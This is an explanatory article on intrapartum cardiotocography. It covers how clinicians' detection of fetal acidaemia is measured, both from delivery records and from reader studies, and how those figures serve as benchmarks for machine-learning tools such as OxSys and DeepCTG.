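# Clinicians' detection rates on cardiotocography as a benchmark for machine-learning tools

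## Fetal heart monitoring in labour and how its accuracy is measured

Cardiotocography (CTG) is the continuous recording of a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labour. Midwives and doctors use the recording, or trace, to look for signs that the baby is running short of oxygen and to help them decide whether the baby must be born quickly. According to the International Federation of Gynecology and Obstetrics (FIGO, 2024), continuous electronic monitoring began in the 1950s and early 1960s and was first sold as cardiotocography in the late 1960s. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) guideline *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025) reports that nearly 90% of women in labour in the United States now have CTG, and that a worrying fetal heart rate accounts for 27.3% of first caesareans there.

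The recording usually comes from two sensors on the mother's abdomen, an ultrasound transducer that follows the baby's heart and a pressure sensor that follows the tightening of the uterus. If the signal is poor, staff can attach an electrode to the baby's scalp once the waters have broken. The older alternative is intermittent auscultation, in which a midwife listens to the heart for at least a minute at a time. For women at low risk in England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) guideline *Fetal monitoring in labour* (2022) sets the interval between checks at no more than 15 minutes in the first stage of labour, while the cervix opens, and 5 minutes in the second stage, from full opening to birth.

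Researchers have trained machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from stored examples, to sort traces into high and low risk. They often compare the results with the share of babies in danger that clinicians detect.

### Oxygen supply and the heart rate

A baby in the womb gets its oxygen from the mother's blood through the placenta. Each contraction squeezes the vessels that carry her blood through the wall of the uterus, so the oxygen supply falls during the contraction and recovers between contractions. Most babies cope with this for hours by sending more blood to the heart and brain and less to other organs. The danger grows when contractions come too close together, the placenta works poorly, something presses on the umbilical cord, or the mother's blood pressure drops, as it can after an epidural.

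If the oxygen shortage lasts, the baby's blood becomes more acidic. *Predicting Intrapartum Acidemia* (Varisco, Steyde and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. Carbon dioxide that the baby cannot pass to the mother builds up and lowers the blood's pH, which is called respiratory acidaemia. Tissues that remain short of oxygen can make energy without it for a limited time, but this produces lactic acid, which leads to metabolic acidaemia. Beyond that point, organs are injured, and the baby may die or develop neonatal encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function in the newborn.

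The baby's brain controls the heart rate through two sets of nerves, one that speeds the heart and one that slows it. The balance between them shifts with the oxygen supply, but also with sleep, opioid drugs given to the mother, infection and pressure on the head. A heart rate trace is therefore indirect evidence about the oxygen supply, and clinicians interpret it by its features.

The baseline is the average heart rate over about ten minutes, excluding temporary rises and dips. It is normally between 110 and 160 beats a minute, and a rise during labour can mean infection or lack of oxygen. Variability is the small, irregular fluctuation around the baseline that makes a healthy trace look jagged. NICE puts the normal range at 5 to 25 beats a minute. Variability falls for a while when the baby sleeps, but variability below 5 beats a minute for more than 50 minutes is a serious sign. Accelerations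 are brief rises of at least 15 beats a minute that last at least 15 seconds, and they generally indicate a healthy baby.

Decelerations are dips in the fetal heart rate below its baseline. An early deceleration mirrors the contraction and is usually a harmless result of pressure on the head. Variable decelerations fall abruptly, typically because a contraction has compressed the cord, and are very common in uncomplicated labours. They cause more concern when they last over a minute or recover slowly. A late deceleration is a gradual dip that reaches its lowest point after the contraction has peaked, which suggests the placenta is delivering too little oxygen. Since November 2025, NICE has put late decelerations in its most serious class, however long the pattern lasts.

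Guidelines combine these features into an overall grade. NICE marks contractions, baseline, variability and decelerations as white, amber or red. A trace is normal if all four are white, suspicious if one is amber, and pathological if one is red or two are amber. ACOG uses three categories. The first is normal, the third is plainly abnormal, and the second covers everything else, which makes it so broad that it predicts acidaemia poorly. Both bodies tell staff to consider the trace alongside other aspects of the labour, such as slow progress or signs of infection.

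### What staff can do about a worrying trace

Staff usually respond to a worrying trace by first treating the likely cause. They may turn the mother off her back, reduce or stop oxytocin (the drug that strengthens contractions), give another drug that relaxes the uterus, or correct low blood pressure. ACOG also accepts amnioinfusion (running fluid into the womb to cushion the cord) and a bolus of intravenous fluid. NICE advises against amnioinfusion and reserves intravenous fluids for women with low blood pressure or signs of sepsis. Neither recommends giving the mother oxygen for the baby's sake. These measures often improve the trace, so a clinician can recognise a real problem and resolve it without an operation.

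If doubt remains, staff can test the baby directly. They can stroke the scalp with a finger and look for an acceleration, or take a drop of blood from the scalp and measure its acidity. Scalp blood sampling was meant to distinguish babies in danger from those with an alarming trace but normal blood, but support for it has weakened. It is rare in the United States. NICE's committee explains in *Rationale and impact* that it found very limited evidence, none of it showing better outcomes, and worried that the procedure delays births that should go ahead. It did not advise against sampling because an Irish trial was under way. That trial, reported by Yambasu, Boland and colleagues (2025) in *Digital foetal scalp stimulation versus foetal blood sampling to assess foetal well-being*, planned to randomise 2,500 women but randomised only 43. Caesareans were performed on 8 of the 20 women allocated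 to scalp stimulation and 11 of the 23 allocated to blood sampling, numbers too small to show whether the methods differ.

The last resort is to deliver the baby. A caesarean is possible at any stage of labour. Forceps or a vacuum cup can speed up a vaginal birth only once the cervix has opened fully and the head is low enough. When the heart rate drops suddenly and stays down for 9 minutes, NICE tells staff to speed up the birth, and to do so sooner if there are other significant risk factors.

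### Cord blood pH as a stand-in for harm

Clinicians cannot routinely measure the oxygen reaching a baby's brain during labour, so they check after the birth whether a warning was correct. They clamp a length of umbilical cord, draw blood from one of its arteries and measure the blood's pH. The umbilical arteries carry blood from the baby to the placenta, so the sample reflects the baby's own condition. A lower pH means more acid, and because the scale is logarithmic, a fall of 0.3, say from 7.3 to 7.0, means twice the concentration of acid.

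The number of babies classed as acidaemic depends on the pH cut-off, which studies disagree on. Varisco and colleagues cite a review that found a pH below 7.20 in roughly 7 to 9% of births, below 7.10 in 1 to 3%, and below 7.00 in 0.26 to 1.3%. The strictest common definition also requires a base deficit of at least 12 mmol/L. Base deficit measures how much of the blood's capacity to neutralise acid has been used up. About 14 babies in 10,000 meet both conditions.

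Researchers use pH because the outcomes that matter most are rare and sometimes slow to appear. A hospital with 5,000 births a year would expect about 7 babies to meet the strictest definition, compared with 50 to 150 with a pH below 7.10, and cerebral palsy may take years to diagnose. A laboratory can measure cord pH within minutes, and acidaemia lies on the path from oxygen shortage to injury. But most babies with mild acidaemia suffer no lasting harm, and some injured babies were hurt before labour began. A tool that predicts low pH well may therefore predict injury much less well.

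### Counting hits and false alarms

Once researchers have decided which babies were compromised, they can score any method of flagging them, whether a clinician's judgement or a program's alarm. In an invented example of 10,000 labours, 100 babies are compromised.

| | Compromised | Unaffected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 40 | 990 | 1,030 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,910 | 8,970 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

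Sensitivity, also called the detection rate or true-positive rate, is the share of compromised babies that the method flags, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of unaffected babies that it flags, here 990 out of 9,900, or 10%. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, here 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged babies who are compromised, here 40 out of 1,030, or 3.9%. Because unaffected babies far outnumber compromised ones, even a false-positive rate of 10% produces about 25 false alarms for every correct one.

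Positive predictive value changes with the proportion of compromised babies in a study, even when sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same. If researchers assemble 10,000 traces, 2,000 of them from compromised babies, the same rates as before give 800 correct flags and 800 false ones, and the predictive value rises from 3.9% to 50%.

Medical researchers also mix up the terms. In a widely cited 1996 analysis, Nelson and colleagues gave CTG a "false positive rate" of 99.8% for cerebral palsy. That figure is the share of babies with certain abnormal patterns who did not develop cerebral palsy, which is one minus the positive predictive value. A false positive rate of 99.8% in the sense used here would mean that staff flagged almost every healthy baby.

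A classifier normally gives each trace a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In the invented example, lowering the threshold might catch 60 of the compromised babies instead of 40, but also flag 1,980 unaffected babies instead of 990. Sensitivity would rise from 40% to 60% and the false-positive rate from 10% to 20%, without any improvement in the program. Each pair of rates is called an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve joins all the operating points a classifier can reach, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. Random guessing would follow the diagonal. The area under the curve summarises performance in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of compromised from unaffected babies.

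Clinicians' yes-or-no decisions over a set of labours give a single point on the same graph. The natural comparison is between their sensitivity and the sensitivity on the classifier's curve at the clinicians' false-positive rate.

### What the trials of continuous monitoring found

Randomised trials test whether monitoring does any good, which these measures cannot show because a correct warning helps only if staff act on it in time. Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues (2017), in the Cochrane review *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*, pooled 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. Twelve of the trials compared continuous CTG with intermittent listening. In the table, the risk ratio is the rate with CTG divided by the rate with listening, and a 95% confidence interval that includes 1 means the trials did not establish a difference.

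| Outcome | Listening, per 1,000 | CTG, per 1,000 | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seizures in the newborn | 3 | 1 | 0.50 (0.31–0.80) |
| Death around birth | 3 | 3 | 0.86 (0.59–1.23) |
| Cerebral palsy | 3 | 4 | 1.75 (0.84–3.63) |
| Caesarean | 36 | 59 | 1.63 (1.29–2.07) |
| Forceps or vacuum birth | 102 | 118 | 1.15 (1.01–1.33) |

The first row looks like more than a halving because the reviewers rounded the rates to whole numbers. The one clear benefit for babies is fewer seizures, and nobody knows how much that matters in later life. The reviewers calculated that monitoring 667 women continuously would prevent one seizure and lead to 15 extra caesareans, or one for every 44 women. That assumes the low caesarean rate of the old trials, 3.6% in the listening groups. At a starting rate of 15%, which is closer to modern practice, there would be 61 extra caesareans for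 each seizure prevented.

The results on death and cerebral palsy are less certain. Alfirevic and colleagues calculate that a trial would need more than 50,000 women to show that CTG prevents one death per thousand births, so the pooled trials could have missed a worthwhile effect. The apparent rise in cerebral palsy comes mostly from a small Seattle trial of very premature babies. In the much larger Dublin trial of 1985, the rates were 0.18% with CTG and 0.15% with listening. Most of the trials predate 1994, only two were high quality, and staff always knew which kind of monitoring a woman had.

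The 2017 Cochrane review, whose search for trials ended in November 2016, is still the current version on Cochrane's summary page, and ACOG relied on it in October 2025. ACOG also cites a 2021 network meta-analysis, a method that compares several techniques at once by linking trials that have a technique in common. It covered 33 trials and 118,863 women, according to MDedge, and found 17% fewer emergency caesareans with intermittent listening than with CTG. A study of 1.7 million American births linked monitoring to fewer early deaths, which favours CTG, but the women were not assigned to a method, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

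The trials compared monitoring policies, and the review does not report how many compromised babies the staff recognised or missed. Machine-learning papers do report detection rates, and they claim that a model outperforms clinicians because it detects more compromised babies at the same false-positive rate, for example 53% against the clinicians' 31%.

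## Clinicians' detection counted from emergency deliveries

The clinicians' 31% detection rate is based on how babies were delivered. Researchers at the University of Oxford took a group of babies born with acidaemia and counted a baby as "detected" if staff had delivered it by caesarean, forceps or vacuum and the record gave fetal distress as the main reason. They counted the rest as "missed". They did not ask the midwives and doctors how they had interpreted the trace.

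Georgieva, Redman and Papageorghiou set out this benchmark, based on delivery records, in *Computerized data-driven interpretation of the intrapartum cardiotocogram* (2017). Their data came from the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford, where the attending clinician filled in an electronic form immediately after the birth. For an operative delivery, the clinician chose the primary reason from a menu of eight: fetal distress, failure to progress, prolonged second stage, placenta praevia (a placenta lying over the cervix), multiple birth, malpresentation, severe pre-eclampsia and previous obstetric history. The electronic record did not include the time when the clinician decided to operate.

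A distress delivery, meaning an operation recorded as being for fetal distress, counts as a flag by the clinicians, and their sensitivity and false-positive rate are calculated from these flags. Every other birth counts as unflagged, whether it was spontaneous or involved an operation recorded as being for another reason.

### The 2017 study and the OxSys program

Georgieva and her co-authors studied 22,790 births between March 2000 and December 2011, all of single babies at 36 weeks or later with a valid cord blood result. They defined severe compromise as stillbirth, death in the first weeks, encephalopathy, or intubation or cardiac massage followed by at least 48 hours in intensive care. They classed the other babies by cord pH as moderately compromised (below 7.05), mildly compromised (7.05 to below 7.15) or normal (7.15 or above). They compared the staff's deliveries for fetal distress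 with the alarms of the team's own program, OxSys 1.5, on the same births.

| Outcome | Births | Distress deliveries | OxSys 1.5 alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe compromise | 187 | 71 (38.0%) | 81 (43.3%) |
| Moderate compromise | 613 | 190 (31.0%) | 221 (36.1%) |
| Mild compromise | 3,197 | 719 (22.5%) | 789 (24.7%) |
| Normal | 18,793 | 3,068 (16.3%) | 2,710 (14.4%) |

Of the 4,048 distress deliveries, 261 (6.4%) were for babies with severe or moderate compromise, compared with 7.9% of OxSys alarms. About 30% of the distress deliveries in the normal group were caesareans, and the rest were forceps or vacuum births.

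OxSys 1.5 relies mainly on decelerative capacity, the average downward movement of the heart rate over 15 minutes of trace. A normal trace scores between 2 and 4 beats a minute. Deep, steep or frequent decelerations raise the score, and a flat trace brings it close to zero. The program recalculates it every five minutes and raises an alarm when it reaches 6.8. The threshold drops to 4 if the mother has pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy marked by high blood pressure, or if the waters contain thick meconium, the baby's first stool. A separate rule raises an alarm when the first hour of the trace is flat, with a decelerative capacity below 1 and no accelerations. A single alarm at any point in labour counts as a detection, except in the last 15 minutes before birth, when staff would have no time to act on it.

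The team chose these thresholds using the same 22,790 births on which it tested the program. It began with a single threshold of 5.8, found that two thresholds caught more severely compromised babies without adding false alarms, and added the flat-trace rule because that raised sensitivity again. Testing a program on the births used to tune it tends to overstate how well it will do on new ones, because the tuning partly fits chance features of the sample. The overstatement is probably small here, with so few adjustable numbers and so many births, but the program's lead over the clinicians was also small. OxSys flagged ten more of the severely compromised babies than the staff did, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.29). For moderate compromise the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06). The difference reached statistical significance only when the team pooled the two groups,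 at 37.8% against 32.6% (p = 0.03). The evidence for the lower false-positive rate is stronger because it comes from almost 19,000 normal births.

Georgieva and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They calculated beforehand that with 187 severe cases they could confirm an improvement only if OxSys reached a sensitivity of 50%. They described the program as an early prototype of limited clinical use and said it had to be tested on independent data before any bedside trial.

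### The neural networks of 2018 and 2019

The Oxford group next tried deep learning, in which a program learns from the raw signal which patterns matter. Petrozziello, Jordanov and colleagues reported the first attempt in *Deep Learning for Continuous Electronic Fetal Monitoring in Labor* (2018). Their data covered 35,429 births, of which 1,470 ended in severe compromise or a cord pH below 7.05. They trained their networks on 30,115 births and tested them on the other 5,314, which removed the main weakness of the OxSys comparison.

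The networks received the last hour of each trace, reduced to one value every four seconds, which gave 900 values each for heart rate and contractions. Only 24% of the records had a usable contraction signal. In the other 76%, the researchers replaced that signal with zeros, so the networks worked from the heart rate alone. One network was convolutional, meaning that it slides short filters along the signal to detect patterns wherever they occur. The other was a long short-term memory network, which reads the signal in order and retains information from earlier values. According to the paper's abstract, the convolutional network detected 42% of compromised babies, compared with 36% for OxSys 1.5, 34% for the clinicians and 30% for the memory network, and its false-positive rate was similar to or lower than the others'.

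Petrozziello et al. (2019) improved the design in *Multimodal Convolutional Neural Networks to detect fetal compromise during labor and delivery*, the source of the comparison between 53% and 31%. The multimodal network (MCNN) has one convolutional branch for the heart rate and another for the contractions, and each reduces its 900 values to 10. A third input consists of ten scores for the quality of the heart rate signal, one for each overlapping 15-minute window of the hour. The network multiplies the heart rate branch's output by these scores, so stretches with a lot of missing signal carry a different weight from clean ones. Further layers combine everything into a probability that the baby is compromised.

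Because only about 4% of the babies were compromised, a network could be right 96% of the time by classifying every trace as healthy. To prevent this, the team weighted an error on one compromised baby as heavily as errors on 24 healthy ones during training. It also tuned the network's design to catch as many compromised babies as possible at a false-positive rate of 15%. This was close to the rate the team had calculated for the clinicians, so their performance influenced the network's design as well as being the benchmark for it.

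The main test set held 4,429 births, 180 with a pH below 7.05 and 4,249 with a normal outcome. At a false-positive rate of 15%, the MCNN detected 53% of the acidaemic babies (about 95), while clinicians' deliveries for distress included 31% (about 56). With 180 babies, each percentage has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The network's sensitivity was 32% at a false-positive rate of 5% and 58% at 20%. The team had moved severely compromised babies without acidaemia to a separate test set, where its networks did worse than the clinicians.

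This result is far stronger than the 2017 one because the program's lead is larger and the test births were not used in training. However, the clinicians' detections were still counted from the same entry on the same form.

### Where the record departs from the clinician's judgement

An operation recorded as for fetal distress shows that staff saw a problem, judged it serious enough to justify the risks of operating, and managed to operate before the birth. A program only has to raise an alarm. This difference changes the clinicians' detection rates in several common situations.

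A midwife may see the heart rate drop while the mother is pushing and call a doctor, but the baby may be born before anyone can apply forceps. If the cord blood is acidic, this counts as a miss in the benchmark, even though the midwife noticed the problem. An OxSys alarm on the same trace would count as a detection if it came 15 minutes before the birth. Such cases make the clinicians' sensitivity too low. They also make the clinicians' false-positive rate too low, because when the baby is well, the midwife's unnecessary alarm doesn't appear in the delivery record.

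The same applies when staff resolve a dip in the heart rate without operating, say by stopping the oxytocin, and a healthy baby is born an hour later. The benchmark counts this as no alarm by the clinicians, but if OxSys also flagged the dip, it counts as a false alarm by the program. If the baby is instead born acidaemic without a distress delivery, the benchmark counts a miss by the clinicians, even though they recognised and treated the problem. If treatment prevented the acidaemia, a correct warning from either the clinicians or OxSys does not count as a detection, which is part of the treatment paradox.

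Many operations have more than one reason. A labour that has stalled for hours often has a deteriorating trace as well, and a doctor who performs a caesarean for both reasons must choose between "failure to progress" and "fetal distress" on the form. In the 2017 data, 11,382 women had an operative delivery, and 7,334 of these were recorded under a reason other than distress. The published tables do not show how many of those 7,334 operations involved the 539 babies with severe or moderate compromise who were counted as missed by clinicians. If operations for other reasons were as common among these babies as among the rest of the births without a distress delivery (39%), about 210 of the 539 had one.

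OxSys flagged 41 more babies with severe or moderate compromise than the clinicians did, so its lead in sensitivity would disappear if staff had also been worried about the baby in 41 of those 210 operations, or about one in five. However, if staff had failed to record distress equally often in the normal group, counting those cases would raise the clinicians' false-positive rate from 16% to about 23%, so they would not necessarily match the program overall. The correction helps the clinicians only to the extent that the unrecorded worry was concentrated among babies who were compromised. This is plausible, since their traces were probably worse, but the records do not show whether it happened.

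Other features of the benchmark favour the clinicians. Because the electronic record gives no decision time, a forceps delivery decided on ten minutes before the birth counts as a detection, while an OxSys alarm at that moment does not. Clinicians also filled in the form after seeing the baby, and may have been readier to select "fetal distress" if the baby was limp than if it was crying, which would raise their sensitivity and lower their false-positive rate. The form's menu has no entry for cord prolapse (the cord slipping out ahead of the baby) or for heavy bleeding from a separating placenta. Staff presumably filed many of these emergencies under fetal distress, so clinicians get credit for detecting them whether or not the trace played any part.

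The size of each of these effects in Oxford is unknown. The most common are probably spontaneous births after a recognised problem, successful treatment without an operation, and operations for mixed reasons. In all three, staff recognised a problem that the count misses. The 31% is therefore best read as the share of acidaemic babies for whom staff operated and named distress as the main reason. The share they were worried about is likely to be higher, and so is the false-alarm rate, which would move the clinicians' point up and to the right on a ROC graph.

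### Arguments for the benchmark

The benchmark has advantages over other measures of clinicians because it records what staff did when they were responsible for a mother and baby, could follow the whole labour, and had to decide whether to operate. Doctors who judge stored traces for a researcher face none of the consequences, and may call a trace abnormal more or less readily than they would on the ward.

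The comparison also scores the clinicians and the program on the same babies, using the same definition of compromise. Georgieva and her co-authors contrasted this with an evaluation of PeriCALM, a commercial program that imitates expert assessment. That evaluation included only babies who were either severely compromised or free of any sign of acidosis, so it could not yield a valid false-positive rate. The Oxford archive also includes borderline babies, in proportions closer to the natural ones.

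The archive over-represents operative deliveries, because staff in Oxford took cord blood at their own discretion and did so more often after such births. Half of the women in the 2017 analysis had an operative delivery, compared with 40% in the wider group of monitored births from which the team drew them. This selection probably raises the clinicians' false-positive rate, since the babies left out were mostly healthy and born without intervention.

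The recorded reason also tracks the baby's condition. Distress deliveries became steadily more common as compromise went from none to mild, moderate and severe, which would not happen if staff picked reasons from the menu arbitrarily. Georgieva and her co-authors also argued that the treatment paradox has a limited effect on their false-positive rate, because it is reasonable to regard an operation as unnecessary when the baby has no acidaemia. This argument is weakened because an early enough operation prevents acidaemia, so some babies in the normal group may be there because staff acted.

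The 2017 study also had a more modest purpose than its figures were later used for. The team wanted a cheap way to improve programs on stored data and to estimate how large a trial would need to be before anyone paid for one. A rough benchmark is enough for that if it stays the same between versions of a program, but a claim that a program recognises danger better than clinicians requires evidence of what the clinicians recognised.

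### How the figure changes in later papers

Later papers give different figures for the clinicians' detection rate, partly because the studies count different babies and partly because of mistakes.

| Paper | Compromised babies counted | Clinicians' sensitivity |
|---|---|---:|
| Georgieva and colleagues, 2017 | Severe | 38.0% |
| Georgieva and colleagues, 2017 | Severe and moderate | 32.6% |
| Petrozziello and colleagues, 2018, abstract | Severe, or pH below 7.05 | 34% |
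| Petrozziello and colleagues, 2018, discussion | Severe, or pH below 7.05 | 31% |
| Petrozziello et al., 2019, quoting 2017 | Severe and moderate | 32.2% |
| Petrozziello et al., 2019, own test set | pH below 7.05 | 31% |

The 2017 counts give 261 babies out of 800, or 32.6%, so the 32.2% in the 2019 introduction is a small error. The 2018 paper's abstract lists the rival methods' results in brackets, starting with 30%, which is the memory network's figure but could be mistaken for the clinicians'. The convolutional network's sensitivity is 42% in the abstract and 44% in the discussion, while the table of results gives 36% on the test births and 44% on the training births, all at a false-positive rate of 15%. Depending on which figures are compared, the network's lead over the clinicians ranges from 2 to 13 percentage points. The test-set result of 36% is the most cautious choice, and the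 lead it gives could be due to chance.

Asfaw, Jordanov and colleagues (2023) made a larger error in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Predicting Adverse Birth Outcomes*, a study of the first 20 minutes of the trace. They gave the 2017 clinicians' detection rate for severe compromise as 35%, with a false-positive rate of 16%, but the original detection rate is 38%. Their own network had the same two values, so they may have copied the wrong line. They also gave OxSys a false-positive rate of 16.45% instead of 14.4%. The higher figure is correct if every baby without severe compromise counts as unaffected, including those with acidaemia. By that definition, the 2017 clinicians' false-positive rate rises from 16.3% to 17.6%.

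The same paper applies the benchmark to the start of labour, using figures from Lovers, Ugwumadu and Georgieva (2022), whose *Cardiotocography and Clinical Risk Factors in Early Term Labor* covered 27,927 Oxford births. Here clinicians "detect" a severely compromised baby only if they carry out an emergency delivery for presumed fetal compromise within two hours of the start of monitoring. Five babies met that condition, which gives a sensitivity of about 3% at a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Asfaw and colleagues set their network to the same false-positive rate and obtained a sensitivity of 2.4%. Neither percentage is a good measure of who recognises trouble early, because a doctor who is uneasy about the first trace will usually keep watching or treat the cause, and under the two-hour limit all such cases count as misses.

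Mendis, Palaniswami and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2017 figures correctly in their review of the field, *Computerised Cardiotocography Analysis for the Automated Detection of Fetal Compromise during Labour*, and pointed out that the gains in sensitivity were not statistically significant.

*Exploring the potential cost-effectiveness of a new computerised decision support tool* (Campbell, Ratushnyak and colleagues, 2024) has since used the benchmark in an economic analysis, with data from 22,833 monitored labours in Oxford from 2013 to 2018. Staff had performed an operative delivery for presumed compromise in 38 of the 101 cases of severe compromise, again a sensitivity of 38%, and in 13% of the other labours. The close match with the earlier period suggests that the 2017 figure was not specific to the years it covered, at least in this hospital. But the paper describes the 38 babies as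 having had "an alert correctly raised during labour", treating the reason for delivery entered on a form as a warning given at the time.

The wording affects the economic model's projected benefit. Based on simulations on past births, the model assumes that a newer version of the Oxford tool would raise sensitivity to 55% and specificity from 87% to 90%. In this group of labours, that means identifying 18 more severely compromised babies. The model then assigns those labours the types of delivery and the survival rates seen where staff had operated for distress. If staff already knew that some of the 18 were in danger, an alarm would have given them no new information, and the projected benefit for those babies would shrink.

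Campbell and colleagues' study appears to be the latest to rely on the delivery-record benchmark. More recent work compares programs with people's own readings of the trace. *Cardiotocography-Based Experimental Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) did so with data from a collection of 38,073 births at six centres. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics* (2026), describes a multicentre model that identified babies with a pH below 7.20 about as well as expert clinicians did, with an area under the ROC curve of only about 0.68.

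## Clinicians' detection measured by re-reading recorded traces

In a reader study, researchers show clinicians stored traces from past labours, conceal how the babies fared, and ask them to judge each trace. Researchers can calculate sensitivity and the false-positive rate directly from the answers. A trace that a reader considers dangerous counts as a flag whether or not anyone operated on the mother, so the method captures concern that delivery records miss.

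A midwife or doctor at the bedside has to decide whether to act now, but can examine the woman and can often wait ten minutes and look again, whereas someone reading a recorded trace usually sees one stretch of it and gives one answer. Researchers may ask the reader whether the trace is abnormal, what they would do about it, or what they guess the cord pH to be, and the result depends heavily on which question they ask.

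### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Farquhar, Armstrong and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician Identification of Birth Asphyxia Using Intrapartum Cardiotocography Among Neonates*, asked readers whether each trace was abnormal and what they would do. New Zealand recorded 149 term babies with moderate or severe encephalopathy in 2010 and 2011. Of these births, 83 involved no sudden emergency during labour, and 35 of those had a readable hour of trace from the right period. The team mixed these 35 traces with 105 from healthy babies, so a quarter of the babies were affected.

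Five midwives and five obstetricians read the traces. All worked on a labour ward and had completed a course in fetal monitoring within the previous two years, and their median experience was 16 years. They saw the second-to-last hour before birth, with a short clinical history, and did not know that any of the babies had encephalopathy.

On average, the readers called the trace abnormal for 75% of the affected babies and 33% of the healthy ones. They recommended immediate action (a scalp blood sample or delivery) for 41% of the affected babies and 13% of the healthy ones. For about a third of the affected babies, they called the trace abnormal but did not recommend immediate action.

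The figures for action resemble the Oxford delivery records of 2017, in which staff had operated for distress on 38% of severely compromised babies and 16% of normal ones. The resemblance may be partly coincidence, since Farquhar and her co-authors left out sudden emergencies, chose very healthy babies for comparison and counted a blood sample as action. But it supports the view that delivery records show when clinicians act, and that clinicians worry about many more babies than they deliver for distress. If worry counts as detection, a third of the healthy babies become false alarms. The assessment form contributed to this by classing any trace with repeated variable decelerations, which are common, as abnormal.

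An older British study imitated a real labour more closely. *A multicentre comparative study of 17 experts and an intelligent computer system* (Keith, Beckley and colleagues, 1995) compared experts from 16 hospitals with a program that applied more than 400 rules, using 50 cases from a database of high-risk labours. *Multicentre Validation of an Intelligent System for Managing Labour* (Keith, Beckley and colleagues, 1996) also reports the study and describes its procedure. A referee drew each trace out of a sealed box 15 minutes at a time, so the expert could not see what came next or guess how long the labour had lasted. Experts could ask for the result of a scalp blood sample or a vaginal examination, and the case ended when they decided to deliver.

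Under these conditions the experts did well. Twelve of the babies had a cord pH below 7.05, and most experts recommended an operative delivery for 10 of them. In the 11 labours that had ended in a normal birth and a healthy baby, even the worst-performing experts recommended only two unnecessary caesareans. But with only 12 low-pH babies, the result is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere between about 55% and 95%. The experts were also probably better than the average clinician on duty, because department heads had nominated them.

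The British study also allows a rare comparison between expert readers and ward staff on the same babies. In four labours that ended in acidosis, staff took no action and the baby was born spontaneously, whereas the experts tended to recommend delivery. A benchmark based on delivery records would count all four as misses, whether or not the staff had seen the danger. The program performed about as well as the experts and was more consistent, but it failed to recommend delivery for one asphyxiated baby that 14 of the 17 experts also missed.

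### Guessing the cord pH

Recent reader studies are much larger and address a narrower question. In *Large-scale analysis of interobserver agreement and reliability in cardiotocography interpretation during labor*, Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues (2024) built a website on which 120 clinicians looked at up to 100 traces and predicted whether the cord pH was below 7.15. Half of the babies had a pH below 7.15, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The readers were right 58% of the time. The abstract also gives their sensitivity as 58%, but the figures for midwives, obstetricians and trainees range from 50% to 56% and imply an overall value of about 53%.

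*Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour* (Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues, 2026) used the website to test whether a program called DeepCTG helps clinicians read traces. The study recruited 211 midwives, obstetricians and trainees from 23 countries, who gave 8,219 answers. Each reader could judge up to 100 traces of the last 45 minutes before birth, again split equally between babies with a pH above and below 7.15. For a random two-thirds of the traces, the screen also showed DeepCTG's analysis, which marked accelerations and decelerations and estimated the probability of acidaemia. After each answer, readers learned whether they had been right.

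Without the program, readers detected 49.3% of the acidaemic babies and wrongly flagged 41.3% of the others. Their success rate was 54.0%, hardly better than guessing. With the program, they detected 61.7% of the acidaemic babies, and their success rate rose to 61.4%. They wrongly flagged 38.8% of the others, which was not a significant change.

DeepCTG did better alone than the readers did with its help, except for babies with a pH below 7.05, where the two were about equal. It disagreed with readers on 34.6% of answers and was right in 67.5% of those disagreements, which implies a success rate of about 70% overall. Readers who had its estimate in front of them still went against it almost a third of the time. (The paper gives this share as 41.0%, and 31.6% for unassisted readers, but only the reverse is consistent with the total of 34.6%.)

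These results depend on only 100 traces, but the published confidence intervals are as narrow as if every answer concerned a different baby, so they overstate how reliably the results would carry over to other labours. Ben M'Barek and colleagues also report that the program made readers more alike, because the standard deviation of their success rates fell from 12.0 to 8.2 percentage points. But each reader judged about twice as many traces with the program as without it, which would by itself have reduced the standard deviation to about 8.5 points if most of the spread was due to chance.

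The difficulty of the task partly explains why unassisted readers did so badly. A pH just below 7.15 is a mild abnormality, and in the 2024 study readers were right about only 44% of babies with a pH between 7.05 and 7.13, compared with 80% of those below 6.98. The 2026 experiment also left out caesareans, so every trace came from the end of a vaginal birth, when pushing makes the signal harder to interpret. Readers knew the baby's sex, birth weight and gestational age, but nothing about the progress of the labour. The 54% success rate therefore measures how well people can tell mild acidaemia from a normal blood pH using the end of a trace, which clinicians on a ward rarely have to do.

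Costa, Santos and colleagues (2010), in *Access to computerised analysis of intrapartum cardiotocographs improves clinicians’ prediction*, reported a larger benefit from computer help. Three experienced clinicians read 204 traces, 104 of which were randomly chosen to include an analysis by the program Omniview-SisPorto. They predicted the cord pH correctly in 70% of cases with the analysis and 46% without it. The 2026 paper cites this result alongside its own, but Costa and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.10 of the true pH. The improvement from 46% to 70% is not a gain in detection rate, because someone who guessed 7.25 for every baby in an ordinary group of births would often be correct by this standard without identifying any baby in danger.

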